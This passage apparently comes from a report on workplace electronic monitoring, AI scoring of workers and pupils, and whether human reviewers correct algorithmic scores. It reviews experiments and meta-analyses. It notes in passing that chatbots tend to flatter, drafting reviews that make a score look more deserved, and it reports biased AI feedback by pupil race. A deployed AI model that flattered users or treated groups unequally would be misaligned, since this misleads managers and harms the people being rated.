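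*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, gives detailed effect sizes for 73 samples with 17,512 people, and the published figures may differ somewhat. The table shows the correlations with monitoring, where a positive number means that monitored workers had more of the outcome measured.

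| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, earlier version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | 0.34 | – |
| Counterproductive behaviour | – | 0.09 |

If an employer monitors half its staff and stress follows a bell curve in both halves, a correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if monitoring made no difference. With a correlation of 0.11, it would be 56. The monitored worker would feel more intruded upon about 70 times in 100, so monitoring is much more clearly linked to that feeling than to stress.

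Neither correlation for overall performance is distinguishable from zero. The earlier version found a small positive correlation of 0.11 for core job tasks alone, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It is too weak for employers to expect much improvement, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of evidence of improvement as proof that monitoring never helps.

König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviewed the wider research and reached much the same conclusion: a neutral effect on performance, slightly more strain and slightly worse job attitudes. This agreement adds only limited support, because all three works draw on much the same literature and König co-wrote one of the meta-analyses. Still, if monitoring reliably produced large gains, some sign of them should have appeared in at least one of the works.

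Employers monitor workers partly to prevent counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the firm's resources or humiliating colleagues, but monitoring is correlated with more of this behaviour. This may be because workers who feel distrusted retaliate. But nearly all of these studies were observational and took place in real workplaces, so the correlation may also arise because employers monitor more closely where people already misbehave.

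### Which kinds of monitoring are stressful

The claim that all types of monitoring raise stress is not fully supported, because no study measured stress under monitoring meant purely for training and development. Many employers now describe AI scoring this way. In the earlier version, the correlation with stress was 0.15 for monitoring used in appraisals, 0.16 for administrative or safety monitoring and 0.19 for monitoring with no stated purpose. The 0.16 figure comes from only four samples and could be due to chance.

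Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 in studies where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it did not. For job satisfaction, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.10. Coaching systems provide feedback, so this is indirect evidence that calling a system "coaching" may not make it less stressful. However, this was an exploratory comparison between different studies, and the jobs with feedback may have been more stressful anyway.

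Workers' reactions to monitoring also seem to depend on who sees the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment at a German university in which 886 people responded to imagined workplaces. When managers had access to the data, participants expected to feel more anxious about being judged and felt that their privacy was more invaded. People can misjudge how they would feel in a real job, but the result supports showing coaching marks only to the worker.

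Transparent monitoring is fairly clearly linked with better attitudes among workers. The correlation was 0.24 in the earlier version, the same as for giving workers some control over the monitoring. More invasive monitoring was linked with worse attitudes, with a correlation of −0.17. There were too few studies to calculate whether transparency also reduces stress, but *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) lists five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring made it less stressful.

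Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in real workplaces and 0.00 in laboratories. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, whereas employees may be monitored for years by someone who can dismiss them. The laboratory figure is therefore probably too low for real jobs. But only three of the workplace studies were experiments, so the workplace figure could be too high if employers tend to monitor stressful jobs.

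### How an average of zero can hide gains and losses

Kalischko and Riedl tallied the results of 20 studies of monitoring and performance. Monitored workers did better in nine, worse in four and about the same in seven. This tally gives a study of 30 people the same weight as one of 3,000, but it shows how much the results vary.

Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the correlations follow a bell curve around their average of −0.01, monitoring would go with better performance in about 46 per cent of settings and worse performance in the rest. About two-thirds of settings would have a correlation between −0.11 and 0.09. Some of this variation comes from differences in how researchers ran their studies, but probably not all of it.

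Task difficulty may explain some of the variation in monitoring's effects. In seven of the studies that Kalischko and Riedl reviewed, harder tasks weakened monitoring's effect on performance. *Adverse Effects of Control* (2021) reports a field experiment in which remote workers performed worse after their employer introduced a control mechanism. Nearly all of the decline was on challenging tasks, and simple tasks were unaffected. The decline came mainly from workers who had been motivated by something other than money.

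An employer could easily miss this kind of loss. Suppose a team handles 90 simple claims and ten difficult ones a week, and monitoring causes it to mishandle two of the difficult ones. The success rate falls by only two percentage points, but those two claims may be worth more than the other 98 combined.

Other studies found improvements. In *The Invisible Eye?*, call-centre staff had better call quality when electronic assessments were more frequent. Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, ran a field experiment in Kenya with remote workers whose pay depended on only some parts of their job. Making the monitors' activity more visible improved their performance on the parts that didn't affect pay. Critics of measurement would predict the opposite, since they expect people to neglect work that isn't rewarded. Siegel and colleagues also cite an experiment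 in which airline captains saved the most fuel when they had a target for it, so gains aren't confined to routine work.

*Money or Monitoring* (2025) describes an experiment in which a car manufacturer in China randomly varied how closely it monitored new hires and how large a signing bonus they received. Closer monitoring raised output and managers' ratings of performance, but more people quit. Larger bonuses also raised output, because new hires worked longer hours, and fewer of them quit. Monitoring might suit a factory that can replace workers cheaply, but a factory that spends months training them might lose more from resignations than it gains. The experiment tested monitoring in general, not monitoring software specifically.

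König told Scientific American that workers might briefly improve under monitoring but tend to return to their normal routines. His review cites growing evidence that even police body cameras don't change the behaviour of officers or the public much in the long run. A month-long trial could therefore make monitoring look more effective than it is.

### Whether workers know the reason

The clearest example of opposite effects canceling out comes from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly varied whether workers had tracking software and whether they received a reason for it. On average, the software had no significant effect on performance.

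In *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, Clark describes how Kala and Lyons divided the 434 workers, all of whom had been using the tracking software, into stronger and weaker performers. The researchers told the stronger performers that they had done well. They allowed some of them to switch the software off as a reward, allowed others to do so without explanation, and required the rest to keep it on. They told the weaker performers that they needed to improve. They required some of them to keep the software on because of their poor output, required others to do so without explanation, and allowed the rest to switch it off.

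Stronger workers who were allowed to switch off the tracker without being told why produced about 17 per cent less than those who stayed monitored. Scientific American reports a fall of "nearly 20 percent" and adds that output did not fall when the workers knew that being allowed to switch it off was a reward. Weaker workers who had to keep the tracker without being told why produced about 17 per cent less than those who could switch it off.

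The table illustrates what happens when an employer gives no reasons. It sets the better result for each kind of worker at 100.

| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger workers | 100 | 83 |
| Weaker workers | 83 | 100 |
| Average | 91.5 | 91.5 |

Monitoring changed everyone's output, but an employer that looked only at the averages would conclude that it made no difference. In practice, the stronger workers start from a higher level, so the two effects would not cancel out exactly.

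Slacking alone can't explain the stronger workers' lower output, because those who had earned the privilege of working without the tracker were just as free to slack. Perhaps the others took its unexplained removal as a sign that the client no longer cared about the work, but the experiment did not establish this. Being free of the tracker wasn't much of a reward, since it did not make the stronger workers more satisfied with the job, and they said they would like more pay.

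The 434 people were split into six groups of about 70, so the figure of 17 per cent is imprecise. Freelancers can also leave a client more easily than most employees can leave an employer. But because people were assigned at random, this study is better evidence that explanations matter than the meta-analyses are. In the earlier version of Ravid and colleagues' paper, monitoring with no stated purpose was associated with the worst task performance, but Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference by purpose.

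### Safety

In December 2017 the United States began requiring nearly all heavy lorries to carry electronic devices that log drivers' hours. These records are much harder to falsify than the old paper logbooks. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the federal mandate for monitoring devices in trucks. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The comparison group was eight large carriers that the rule barely affected because they had installed the devices years earlier.

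After electronic logging devices became mandatory, carriers with a single lorry had 43 per cent fewer violations of the limits on hours, which the devices were designed to reduce. But they also had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among independent owner-operators and by 9 per cent among carriers with two to 20 lorries, according to the University of Arkansas's *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* (2021).

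The likely reason is that drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who could no longer work an extra hour unnoticed could still drive faster. A 600-mile trip takes 12 hours at an average of 50 miles an hour, and finishing it in 11 hours requires an average of about 55. Research also links fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so even a small shift from tiredness to speeding could make the roads more dangerous.

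The evidence that driving changed is stronger than the evidence about crashes. Small carriers may have differed from the eight large ones in other ways that year. The first University of Arkansas account says only that their crashes "may have actually increased". But the promised fall in crashes did not appear in the first nine months.

Other safety monitoring seems to work. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company almost eliminated fatigue-related accidents with the help of headbands that track brainwaves. The headband is far more invasive than a log of driving hours, but it measures fatigue much more directly. A driver can also obey the limit on hours while driving worse.

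For *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (2026), Hazarika, Scott and colleagues interviewed 25 managers about newer systems and followed up with drivers. They conclude that the technology helps when managers use it for constructive coaching, such as showing a driver video of a near miss. Drivers may ignore alarms that go off too often, avoid systems they find intrusive, or rely on automation until their own attention slips. These conclusions are based on informed opinions rather than measured effects on crashes, but they suggest why the same camera could help one fleet and not another.

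### Why surveys can't show the cause

Surveys cover many more kinds of workers than experiments do. *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* surveyed a national sample of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, asking about their overall sense of surveillance so that the questions would apply to any occupation. According to Scientific American, workers who felt watched also reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. In the United States, LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* links more intensive productivity monitoring to anxiety, working at unsafe speeds and a higher likelihood of serious injury.

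Monitoring could cause all of this. A worker who loses points for every pause has a reason to rush, and people who rush are more likely to get hurt. But employers may also choose to monitor jobs that were already fast and stressful. In the invented example below, 60 per cent of call-centre agents and 20 per cent of librarians are stressed, whether or not anyone monitors them.

| | Stressed, monitored | Stressed, not monitored |
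|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agents | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Librarians | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| Total | 520 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 |

Monitored workers are almost twice as likely to be stressed, but monitoring may not be the cause. Researchers can account for some differences between jobs by comparing people in the same occupation, but they can't measure all of them. A bad manager, for instance, may both install a tracker and shout at people.

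Strain at work can also make people more aware of surveillance. The Canadian survey measured how much surveillance people perceived, and someone who is anxious or on bad terms with the boss may notice cameras that a relaxed colleague ignores. Following the same workers before and after their employer introduced monitoring would help to separate these explanations. The surveys show that the people who feel most watched in ordinary jobs are also under more strain, and the experiments help to show how much of that strain monitoring could cause.

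### What carries over to AI scoring

Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, long before LLMs could score calls. Workers might learn how to improve from a good AI note on a call, which they can't do from a keystroke count. But AI can also comment on every call, which could increase stress, since feedback had the strongest link with stress in the older studies.

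The Upwork and car-factory experiments are recent, but they tested the effects of monitoring rather than AI scoring. Their findings probably apply where the mechanism is the same. For example, an adviser whose employer starts scoring every call without saying why has the same reason for suspicion as a freelancer with an unexplained tracker. It is harder to predict whether AI scoring would make difficult work worse, since that may depend on whether the checklist leaves room for judgement.

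An employer could test whether AI scoring improves work by introducing it for randomly chosen staff first and comparing them with the rest after several months. It should judge performance by something outside the AI's checklist, such as whether customers had to call again, because staff may learn to satisfy the checklist without doing better work. It should also compare stress, sick leave and resignations.

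A rise in stress would be easier to detect than a gain in performance. If the effects were as large as in the earlier version of Ravid and colleagues' paper, the employer would need about 105 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in stress, but nearly 1,600 in each for the same chance of detecting the change in performance. A firm with 300 advisers could therefore find out whether scoring was raising their stress, but probably not whether such a small gain in performance was real.

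## Whether human review corrects a wrong score

Meta, Wonder and the Co-op tell critics that people make the decision or can overrule the software. Lawyers advise American employers to include human oversight when managers use AI for appraisals, according to Bloomberg Government, and some laws require it. This oversight is usually human review, in which a person checks an automated rating and has the power to change it.

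Suppose a microphone misses a call-centre agent's first few words, so the software fails her for not greeting the customer. A supervisor who checks only the transcript will find no greeting and confirm the mark. To correct it, the supervisor needs the recording, time to listen to it, the authority to change the mark and a reason to disagree with the software. A supervisor whose own boss treats every change as an unjustified exception also has a reason to leave the mark alone.

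Time is often the scarcest of these. If ten agents each take 800 six-minute calls a month, listening to every call takes 800 hours, or full-time work for about five supervisors. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who influences every decision, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in only when needed. An employer that scores every call rarely has enough supervisors to keep one in the loop for each.

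### Managers who ignore low ratings

A reviewer with enough time and evidence may still reject a score for a bad reason. In *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, published in *The Accounting Review*, Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested whether managers treat high and low scores alike. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes how the researchers asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships.

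The algorithm recommended a high rating to some managers and a low one to others. Some managers could not adjust anything, some could change the final score, and some could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback.

About 60 per cent of managers used the algorithm when its rating was high, but only about 42 per cent did when it was low. Their reluctance to use low ratings was linked to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed. Letting managers change the final score did not make them more likely to use a low rating. Letting them change the weights raised use of the low rating to 63 per cent, about the same as for a high one.

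The researchers attribute this to managers feeling they knew how the algorithm reached its result when they could adjust the weights, and to its reasoning seeming more like their own. Neither the time they spent experimenting nor a general sense of autonomy increased use of the algorithm. The percentages are rough, since an even split of 242 people among the six combinations would leave about 40 in each.

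Managers can use a score more often without rating employees more accurately. Suppose that an algorithm gives 100 employees a low rating and 80 of them deserve it. If managers accept ratings regardless of whether they are right, raising use from 42 to 63 per cent increases the deserved low ratings they accept from about 34 to 50 and the undeserved ones from about 8 to 13. A good reviewer would accept the 80 and reject the 20. The experiment couldn't show whether managers did anything like this, because the employees were hypothetical and had no later work to compare with the ratings.

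A manager who controls the weights and dislikes a low score could look for weights that raise it, since a small change was enough to put Farah ahead of Carl in the earlier example. If managers choose different weights, two employees with identical feedback can also get different ratings, which is the rater noise the software was supposed to remove. An employer could limit both problems by letting managers try out different weights but using one set for everyone in the same job. Managers might then understand the score without being able to manipulate it, though they might also trust it less.

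### Reviewers who approve a wrong score

The opposite failure is over-reliance, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines as switching from a correct first decision to the AI's wrong answer. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions the underlying tendency, automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

Most experiments on personnel decisions concern hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people up to four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured a racial group. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 per cent of the time. HR Dive reports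 that when the AI was severely biased, participants' choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

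The researchers had made the candidates about equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean choosing a less qualified candidate. A manager who has worked with an employee for a year has more evidence for questioning a wrong score, but a supervisor with a long queue of disputed calls may have no more than four minutes for each.

Professionals in a European Commission study were much less likely to follow the AI's advice, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that used both and favoured men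 and Germans, and the researchers warned this second group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI in 55 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory version as often as the fair one. Even this weak influence affected which gender they favoured. Participants without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

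Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, so their scepticism cost them money and did not prevent discrimination. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards said they had put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. People who see their job as applying company policy have little reason to challenge a score that the company paid for.

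In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe within ten minutes. A manager then rated each worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, ratings that paid 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. The manager was a skilled player, a skilled player who saw an AI's recommendation, or the AI alone.

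| Who rated | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Person who saw the AI's rating | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |

The AI's ratings clustered strongly around the middle of the scale, and managers who saw them appear to have moved about a third of the way towards the AI in how often they gave top ratings. Managers with and without AI advice also differed in pay and in how often they rated workers above or below the workers' own estimates, but these differences could be due to chance. The experiment had no independent measure of skill, so it is unclear whether the AI corrected the managers' leniency or made them too harsh.

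Reviewers may override a score mostly when accepting it would cause them trouble. The managers who ignored low ratings in Lin, Cheng and Humphreys' study worried about the employee's reaction. Wilson and colleagues' participants, who accepted biased ratings, would never meet the candidates. If this explains the difference, an employee's own manager will tend to be too lenient, and a distant HR office will tend to be too ready to accept the score.

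### Why the order matters

Seeing the score first can change the standard a reviewer applies. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people without AI recommendations kept to a cautious standard of evidence, while those who saw recommendations shifted their standard as they went. The study calls the recommendations a "moving anchor". A supervisor who sees a score of 70 before playing a call may start listening for reasons to justify that score.

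One remedy is to have the supervisor mark the call before seeing the AI's mark. This also records the supervisor's first opinion, which an employer needs to distinguish over-reliance from a sensible change of mind. But it takes as long as marking the call without AI, so most employers could do it only for a sample of calls.

Independent judgement does not guarantee a better result either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research by Hoffman and colleagues on hiring tests at 15 service-sector firms. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people they hired did worse on average. According to the review, this doesn't show that less discretion is always better. The finding is still a reason for employers to record what happens after managers overrule a system, instead of assuming that each change corrected a mistake.

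### Drivers dismissed by automated message

On 2 October 2020 Stephen Normandin, who had delivered parcels for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years, found he couldn't log in to the company's Flex app. An automated email said his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level". Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) reports that Normandin blamed apartment gates that were locked before dawn and a parcel locker that wouldn't open. He had phoned support about the locker and says they promised to fix it.

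Normandin had ten days to appeal. Two of the replies he received were identical except for the sender's name. Amazon rejected the appeal on 28 October in a message that did not address his specific claims. He was a contractor, so he had no paid leave while he waited.

Amazon's records could show that a parcel had come back but not that the locker was broken. Normandin supplied that evidence, so the appeal depended on whether anyone had the time and inclination to check it. People familiar with the system told Bloomberg that software probably wrote the first few replies to appeals. When managers got involved, they typically reviewed appeals hastily because they had their own performance targets. A former employee said that dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled problems for millions of drivers.

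According to former managers, Amazon knew that the system would make mistakes but decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace. Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said that Amazon had wrongly dismissed them, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happened. Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and said that it investigated all appeals, though it may have done so too hastily to catch mistakes.

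Amazon did correct at least one fault in the system itself. The software had given drivers too little time to reach the delivery station, and designers fixed this after ratings fell widely. Errors that affect thousands of people show up in the totals, but only someone who looks into an individual driver's case is likely to find an error caused by a broken locker, which affects only that driver's record.

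Outside attention sometimes leads a company to reverse a decision. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) reports that several Uber drivers got their accounts back after asking the station's journalists for help. Uber clearly had the authority to reinstate them, whether or not software had removed them.

### Call centres where workers can challenge a score

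Access to review can vary greatly within one industry, as it does in British call centres. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents faced constant voice recording. This typically included sentiment analysis, software that tries to judge the emotion or attitude in a conversation.

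Union representatives said that these scores could change performance-related pay by up to 40 per cent. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers typically assured them that it analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also responded to tone or accent.

In some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but in others this was hard to get. Many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. Such a manager can replay the call and disagree with the score, but can't tell the worker what caused it or how to avoid another bad one.

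Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software where workers could easily challenge scores and managers could correct them. Review may have caused this, but centres that allow challenges may also treat staff better in other ways. Less hostility also doesn't prove that the scores became more accurate. Still, an agent who gets £80 back after a supervisor hears the greeting that the software missed has benefited, whether or not scores became more accurate on average.

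Appeals find only some of the errors. Workers have a reason to contest scores that are too low but not scores that are too high, so appeals can reduce harshness but not leniency. Workers may also fail to appeal when they should. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, whether a rating matched people's own view of their skill affected their sense of fairness less when the AI in the table rated them than when a person did. A second, harsher AI did make workers feel less fairly treated, so employers can't count on workers to accept AI scores without complaint, but a lack of appeals doesn't prove that the scores are right.

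### What company rules ask of managers

JPMorgan tries to keep the decision with the manager from the start. It bans using its chatbot to set scores, promotions or pay, Carrier Management (2025) reports, but managers may use it to help write reviews. The bank describes AI as a "starting point" in its guidance and holds employees responsible for what they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*.

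This rule prevents a manager from simply approving a proposed score, but it is hard to enforce because a manager can ask for a draft first and then choose the score that fits it. Chatbots also tend to flatter, so the draft may make a 4 look more deserved than a 3. The rule doesn't correct the manager's own leniency or bias, since the manager alone chooses the score.

Rippling, a payroll software company, gives AI a larger role. Its Talent Signal system assesses new employees' first 90 days of work and labels them "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". Managers can respond with a thumbs up or down. This is quick, but the employer can't tell from a thumbs down alone whether the system misread the work or the manager wanted to avoid an awkward conversation. Wonder's demand for a convincing argument discourages careless changes, but it also makes it much easier to agree with a recommendation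 than to disagree, even with a wrong one.

Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, told Carrier Management that he would feel bad if an AI graded him and his manager just read out the result, but probably also if his manager judged him after spending a few hours reading 2 per cent of his work. He uses AI to summarise colleagues' feedback and the year's work, then forms his own opinion. This lets a manager consider more evidence in the time available, but mistakes in the summary can mislead the manager.

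### How to check the reviewers

An employer can test its reviewers by planting errors. It could take 100 calls that several experienced people have marked carefully, give 50 of them a wrong AI score and the rest the correct one, and mix them into the supervisors' normal work. If supervisors correct 10 of the 50 wrong scores, review is catching about a fifth of the errors. The employer also needs to check how many of the 50 correct scores they changed, because a supervisor who changed every score would catch every error. The employer should restore the true scores before the test affects anyone's pay.

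Even a reviewer who passes this test can miss group bias. A supervisor who replays one of Imran's calls may find the low mark defensible and be unable to tell that the software would have passed Daniel for the same words. Detecting that bias requires a counterfactual test or a comparison across many calls. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend checking the overrides for bias too, since supervisors who raise Daniel's borderline marks more often than Imran's can create a gap that was not in the software's scores.

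## How the same questions arise for students

Most pupils are children who have to attend school and can't leave if they dislike its software, so their consent to monitoring means even less than an employee's. Grades are also used both to select people for universities and careers and to help pupils learn, so an essay mark can rank a pupil correctly and still fail if the comments teach her nothing. A low score can help a pupil if it brings tutoring, whereas at work it more often costs someone money.

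### How closely AI marks match human marks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies. Most figures for agreement between LLMs and people were between 0.30 and 0.80. The most common measure was quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance).

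Because errors are squared, one error of two grades counts as much as four errors of one grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Unlike a correlation, kappa falls when a program is consistently harsher than human markers. Suppose that human marks have a standard deviation of one point and a program gives every essay exactly one point less. The correlation is 1. The average squared disagreement is 1, compared with 3 if the two sets of marks were paired at random, so kappa is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

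*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, agreed with people on overall essay marks with a kappa of about 0.6. Agreement varied more on separate traits. The study recommends using a small set of essays marked by people to correct consistent harshness or generosity, much as Sunkavalli did. Very small sets were often enough for traits such as grammar, but traits such as argument quality typically needed many more essays.

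The instructions make a large difference. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, ChatGPT's kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the instructions included sample essays from low to high scores as well as the marking criteria. But *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that short lists of keywords generally worked better than full criteria for marking several traits.

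Li and colleagues' review is most informative about older models and older students. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were the most common models, and only three of the 65 studies focused on primary-school pupils. In 53 of the studies, the essays were in English.

Teachers' marks vary too, so a school should compare AI's marks with those its teachers would otherwise give. Tate, who led a study of 1,800 history and English essays, told The Hechinger Report that ChatGPT was "probably as good as an average busy teacher", but she did not think it accurate enough for an essay that affects a final grade. This distinction is sensible because a pupil can ignore a wrong mark on a practice essay and write another.

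The studies disagree about whether AI is too generous. Tate's team found that its marks were too high as often as too low, while *MAGIC* (2025) found some grade inflation. They agree more that AI marks cluster near the middle. In *MAGIC*, Google's Gemma 3 12B gave mostly middling marks while people used the whole scale, and The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes ChatGPT as giving "lots of Cs". This clustering hides both talent and progress. For example, a weak writer who improves from an F to a D may get a C both times.

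### Whether AI treats groups of pupils equally

In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Expert markers had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide but was given no sample essays, and neither it nor the expert markers were given the pupils' race. The Hechinger Report covered the results.

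| Pupils | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

White, Black and Hispanic pupils each lost about 0.9 points. A school that added 0.9 to every mark would correct the average, but Asian American pupils would still be about 0.2 points short.

Johnson and Zhang don't know the cause. Part of it may be centrality, since human raters gave 732 essays the top mark and GPT-4o gave it to only three. Asian American pupils wrote the strongest essays on average, so a model that rarely gives sixes would lower their marks most, even if nothing in their writing revealed their background. Comparing only essays that earned the same human mark would test this. If GPT-4o gave Asian American and White pupils the same average on essays that human raters marked five, its treatment of strong essays would explain the gap.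 The remedy would then be to make the model use the top of the scale, not to hide clues about race.

The Learning Agency found little demographic bias in ChatGPT overall, though the model gave Black pupils lower marks than Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. Older grading programs sometimes gave Asian students higher marks than human graders did. A result for one model from 2024 may not hold for its successors, given how much harshness changed between versions in Sunkavalli's tests.

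Even if a school removes names, the writing may reveal something about the writer. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which language models picked up demographic cues from style alone, and treats style as a possible proxy for a pupil's background. ETS researchers Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that adding AI-written essays for under-represented groups to the marked essays a program learns from can help reduce bias.

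An AI's comments on student work can be biased even when its marks are not. *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*, from The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, describes a counterfactual test in which four LLMs commented on 600 essays by middle-school pupils. The researchers then submitted each essay 12 more times with details such as the writer's race, gender or motivation. All four models praised the same essay more when told that the writer was Black, and corrected the English more when told that the writer was Hispanic.

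Some pupils need encouragement, but extra praise can take the place of more useful comments. One pupil may be told that her essay is powerful, while a classmate with the same essay is told that the second paragraph has no evidence. Mei Tan, who led the study, told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Teachers also sometimes soften criticism of pupils from certain backgrounds, partly to avoid seeming unfair.

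### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to predict which middle-school pupils would finish high school on time. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, family income and race. The state included demographic data to compare each pupil with the most similar earlier pupils, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

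The score was a pupil's estimated chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100. A pupil was "high risk" if the score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5, and "low risk" if the score minus the margin was above 78.5. All others were "moderate risk". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these labels with what happened to about 215,000 pupils.

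| Label | Share of pupils each year | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The labels clearly sorted pupils by risk. Almost everyone in the large low-risk group graduated, as did most of the pupils labelled high-risk. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, which roughly fits the high-risk label but can't be true of all the predictions.

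Whether those were errors depends on what the label meant. A pupil with a score of 70 was labelled "high risk" even though the system gave her a 70 per cent chance of graduating. The label was reasonable as a suggestion to check on her before her classmates, but usually wrong as a forecast that she would drop out. A teacher who saw a red mark beside her name could easily read it as a forecast.

The Markup also reports that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that its scores were closer to the true graduation rates for non-White pupils than for White pupils. Both findings can be right. Suppose a system flags 50 of 1,000 White pupils and 300 of 1,000 Black pupils. In both groups, 30 per cent of the flagged pupils and 3 per cent of the others fail to graduate on time. The flag is then equally accurate for both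 groups, but the system flags about 4 per cent of the White pupils who graduate on time and 24 per cent of the Black pupils who do.

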